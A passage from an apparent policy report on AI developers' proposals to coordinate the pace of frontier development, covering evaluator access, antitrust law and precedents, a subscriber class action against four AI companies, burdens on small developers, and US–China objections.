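The evaluator pledge seems to have weakened in practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised both companies for letting evaluators in but concluded in December that they were not providing the full employee-like access they had promised. He blames the companies' need to protect intellectual property. This is a critic's judgment, and partial access is better than none. But the pledge was the easiest of the three steps and required no agreement between rivals. If the need to protect trade secrets can limit access within three months, it will be a bigger obstacle to any scheme in which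 competitors have to verify one another's pace.

### Why agreeing on pace can count as collusion

Companies that wanted a shared target would also have to deal with antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that agree to produce less usually break this law, because scarcity lets them charge more. An agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers in a similar way, since they pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them. EU law explicitly lists agreements to limit "technical development" among the practices it prohibits, although companies can argue that the benefits justify an exemption.

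A good motive does not always justify an agreement that restrains competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that an industry can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could answer that they were limiting one hazard, not competition in general, and a court might weigh the safety benefits of a narrow technical standard more favourably than those of a general limit on progress.

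Antitrust authorities have reasons to be suspicious of agreements among competitors. In 1969, the US government accused the country's large carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhaust technology. Both cases involved technical cooperation. A pact among AI developers could similarly hold back safety research if its members agreed on a modest standard and stopped trying to beat it.

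Antitrust law treats individual restraint differently from agreed restraint. A company may slow down on its own, even because it has seen a rival slow down, but it risks legal trouble if the two agree to do so. Common commitments work in the games because players can say "I will if you will", but to a court that looks like an offer followed by an acceptance. The law therefore pushes developers towards individual targets, regardless of which kind would make people safer.

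This is why Amodei asked the government for help. He wanted it to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. The two may disagree less than they seem to, because companies run much less legal risk by comparing ways to test a model than by agreeing on when to release it.

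A waiver from the administration may not be enough. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue for damages, and US law lets them claim three times what they lost. If an illegal agreement made a service worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers, they would lose $120 million in a year, and the companies could owe $360 million. Full protection would need a new act of Congress or the use of an existing one. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it this way for medical supplies in 2020.

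According to Kitson, a defence bill in Congress reportedly included a narrower proposal from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to exempt the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. That might help companies warn one another, but as described it wouldn't let them agree on a pace.

### Four subscribers sue four developers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

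The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint cites Amodei's essay and the supportive replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the same day. It also alleges that the coordination began to form with the employees' statement in July.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own progress, but accuse the four companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In this report's terms, they would allow individual targets and a limit imposed by law, but forbid a shared target that the companies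 set for themselves.

The plaintiffs' case therefore depends on whether the companies have adopted a shared target, and there is little public evidence that they have. The replies to Amodei included no rate, no starting date and no way to check compliance. Amodei himself wrote that some forms of coordination on pace would need government support, which suggests that he didn't think the companies had already agreed to them. Musk doubted that research would slow. But an agreement can be illegal without being written down or enforceable, and the plaintiffs may look for private messages that go further than the public ones. They would also have to show that an agreement caused any slowdown. OpenAI's training pauses that summer followed failures in its own systems, so it had reasons to slow down regardless of what its rivals did.

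The day after it was filed, the suit was still a proposed class action, and the companies had not responded to requests for comment. Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their companies' future promises separate. The Accord, signed eleven days after the filing, makes each company responsible for its own technology and does not address pace, though there is no public evidence that the lawsuit influenced its wording.

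### Small companies, sceptics and China

Some critics fear that joint standards will protect today's leading developers. The dispute began before the Accord, over a voluntary scheme under which the US government tests frontier models before release. The government did not publish the rules, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected on behalf of the public that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

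The Accord's requirements could also burden small companies more than large ones. A board committee, an internal checking team and an outside auditor may cost a developer with 200 employees almost as much as one with 5,000. This problem is limited for now because companies that haven't signed don't have to meet the requirements. It would become serious if the signatories' standards became law or if large customers began to require them. Legislators could reduce it by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build.

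Others doubt that the promises mean much. thezvi expects that a determined company could game a required risk report, and thinks tests and audits matter only if they have consequences. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Financial motives add to the suspicion. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that interpretations of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before that listing to a proposal that fell far short of what was needed. Even if Amodei was sincere, a listing would give Anthropic shareholders who expect growth, which would make a voluntary slowdown harder to keep up.

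The objection about foreign rivals comes from both the US and China. Trump responded to the proposed slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. *China Daily* called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

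The Chinese complaint has some basis in Amodei's plan. He wants the United States to pursue safety agreements with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He has suggested, in increasing order of ambition, a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, testing before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent, and argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

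That may be true for the leader, but a shared limit on speed can hurt a laggard more, and the export restrictions would slow it further. The missile treaties worked between two powers with roughly equal arsenals. To get China to accept a limit on speed, the United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to chips for permitted uses, but Amodei proposes to keep restricting chips. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but the agreement doesn't commit either of them to any limit on risk or speed.
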